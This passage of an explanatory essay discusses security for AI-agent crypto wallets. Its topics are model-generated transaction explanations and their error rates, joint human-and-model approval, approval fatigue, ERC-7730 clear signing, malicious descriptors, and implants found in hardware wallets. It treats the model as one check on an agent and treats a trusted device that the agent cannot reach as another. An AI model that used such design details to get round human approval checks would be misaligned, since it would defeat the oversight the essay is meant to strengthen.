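MATEX also depended on outside lookups, mainly web searches and queries to the block explorer Etherscan. When the researchers removed the agent that made them, accuracy fell to 62.8%. A third party can learn from each lookup which contract the user is about to call. A local wallet could store the interfaces of common contracts, but for an unfamiliar one the user would have to choose between privacy and a better explanation.

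Even the full system explained about a quarter of token movements incorrectly, and it sometimes omitted small fees or implicit approvals. It also worked from complete records of past transactions, whereas a wallet has only a simulation before the user signs. The wallet should therefore display the guard's four facts next to any explanation from a model, so that an omission in the explanation doesn't hide a permission.

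### Requiring both the person and the model

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin calls agreement between the user and the model the new "two-factor confirmation". If the model objects to a risky transaction, the user can still approve it, but only with much more effort or after a delay. A delay suits large payments, since many scams depend on rushing the victim. A delayed swap would need a fresh price.

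For example, if the person misses 20% of bad transactions, the model misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent, then 2% of bad transactions (0.2 × 0.1) get past both.

Now suppose the person decides by reading the model's account of the transaction. When the model fails to detect a false invoice or a disguised contract, its account will make the transaction look fine, and the person may approve it for that reason. Up to 10% of bad transactions then pass, which is no better than using the model alone. In an intermediate case, if the person's errors and the model's have a correlation of 0.36, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of related models, 6.3% of bad transactions pass.

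An independent check by the user is of limited use if the user cannot understand the screen. The explorer-only group in the MATEX study approved 64% of the malicious transactions. If a user with that approval rate worked with a model that independently missed 10% of malicious transactions, 6.4% would still get through. The user needs an explanation, preferably one that does not come from the model doing the checking.

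The guard's table and templates can provide this. The wallet could show them first and add the model's opinion only when the model objects, so the user does not see a reassuring summary before the facts. Users may still treat the absence of an objection as approval.

Requiring both the person and the model to approve a transaction also blocks more honest transactions. If each wrongly refuses 8% of honest transactions, and their errors are independent, together they block about 15%.

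### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to a prompt they see all the time. Qin and Duan cite earlier research in which users routinely clicked through signing requests and generic warnings lost their effect through repetition. They also cite the idea of a "compliance budget", in which attention is a limited resource and every security decision uses some of it.

There is little evidence about fatigue with agent wallets in particular. Participants in the signature experiment judged six requests and those in the MATEX attack test judged ten, too few to show what happens after hundreds. The participants were also unusually patient, spending about 53 seconds on each request when they had the explanations. At that pace, ten requests a day would take about nine minutes, and it seems unlikely that many people would keep it up.

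Attacks are rare compared with honest transactions, so users can learn to ignore warnings from even a fairly accurate model. If one request in 1,000 is malicious and the model flags 10% of the honest ones, the user will see about 100 false alarms for every malicious request. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would still leave about ten.

A wallet can prompt the user less often by exempting small amounts and by combining an allowance and the swap that uses it in one confirmation. It can also reserve its strongest warnings for a few serious problems, such as an unknown recipient or a permission that outlasts the transaction, and give the reason in each warning. Prompting for everything takes up the user's attention with payments that the guard's rules could have handled, even if it may look safer.

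### What a signing device can show

A confirmation on the laptop's own screen is only as reliable as the laptop. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) proves that a person's approval counts only if it comes through a trusted device, or an equivalent, that the agent cannot reach.

A hardware wallet can serve as that device, but only if the user can understand what its screen shows. The tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* on Ethereum's website explains that without clear signing, hardware wallets show contract calls as raw hexadecimal and require the user to turn on blind signing.

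ERC-7730 is a standard format for descriptors, small files that a wallet can use to make such calls readable. Each descriptor lists a contract's addresses, names the project behind it, and gives a label and display format for each value in a function.

1. The wallet finds the descriptor that matches the transaction's blockchain and contract address.
2. The function code in the calldata leads to the entry for swapExactTokensForETH.
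3. The entry identifies the first value as an amount of the token being sold. The wallet looks up USDC's six decimal places and displays "Send: 1,000 USDC". It converts the minimum output in the same way and displays 0.398 ETH.
4. The wallet displays the recipient, by name if it knows one, and turns the deadline into a readable date.

A descriptor can also define a one-line summary, such as the tutorial's "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". This line omits the recipient, so it would read the same if the tokens went to a thief. The tutorial's full list of fields includes the recipient, and a device with a small screen should make the user scroll through that list instead of showing only the summary.

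This approach, known as clear signing, describes the call but doesn't check whether its values make sense. If the agent misplaced a decimal point, the device would correctly display a minimum of 0.0398 ETH, and the user would have to notice that this was far too low. The descriptor also can't show the simulated result or an older allowance that is still in force, so the guard has to check those on the laptop.

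A smart-contract wallet also makes confirmation harder because the trade is nested inside another call. In Ghosh's design, the device signs a call to executeChecked, which contains the approval and the swap. The device must be able to decode these inner calls to show the user the trade.

### Who writes the descriptions

Anyone can write a descriptor without changing the contract, so older applications can support clear signing. However, a thief could also submit a descriptor that makes a dangerous call look routine.

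The public registry has some defenses against this. Software compares each descriptor with the contract's verified interface and checks the display against test transactions, and the maintainers look for malicious submissions. The tutorial warns that inclusion in the registry is not an audit or an endorsement. Auditors can separately use the ERC-8176 standard to sign a statement that a descriptor is accurate. Each wallet then decides which auditors and registries to trust.

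Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, introduced clear signing in 2023 and describes it as a display layer that the signing device verifies. Descriptors, which specify how to display a transaction, normally reach the device through the laptop, where malware could substitute false ones, so the device has to verify them itself. In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation became the neutral steward of the descriptor registry.

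Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* notes that the standard does not specify where wallets should find descriptors. A local wallet could therefore keep its own copy of the registry instead of looking up each contract on a server.

A descriptor identifies a contract only by the address that users call, so if the contract is upgraded, the device could display an old description of a function that now does something else. The guard should therefore check for changed code before it sends the transaction to the device. It should also refuse calls that have no trusted descriptor, unless the user has another way to read them.

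### Tampered devices and inspectable chips

A clear screen offers little protection if someone altered the device before the user bought it. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reports that thieves used hardware implants hidden in Ledger wallets to take about $102 million in October. The affected wallets came from CryptoBilis, a reseller in Malaysia that Ledger had authorized, so the usual advice to buy from an approved seller would not have helped. Later reports described implants in Ledger wallets sold in Germany.

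Trezor, another manufacturer, warned that some of its devices may contain an implant that steals the seed, the master secret from which a wallet derives its keys (Markovic, 2026, *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant*).

These cases strengthen the argument for hardware that its owners can inspect, which fits Buterin's warning that autumn, "Not your silicon, not your keys". *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) presents a mostly open chip for high-assurance uses. An open design lets outsiders look for flaws, but buyers also need to know whether the chip in their device matches that design.

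bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains one partial check. When a computer starts, it can clear or fingerprint all the memory it knows about, which limits where malicious code could hide. But a chip's designer could include extra memory that the software can't see. Infrared images can reveal memory blocks without damaging the chip. They are too coarse to show individual bits, but on chips made with a 22-nanometer process, such as the Baochip-1x, they can limit how many bits a block could hold. An inspector can compare that limit with the published design.

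This check would not reveal every malicious change to a chip. Inspectors also have to examine the rest of the device, because an implant could be outside the main chip. A photograph in Zetter's article shows an implant inside a Ledger Nano X.

Few buyers can do any of this at home. Someone with large savings could instead use a smart-contract account that requires signatures from two devices, made by different companies and bought from different sellers. A thief who got the key from one tampered device would still need a signature from the other device to move the money.
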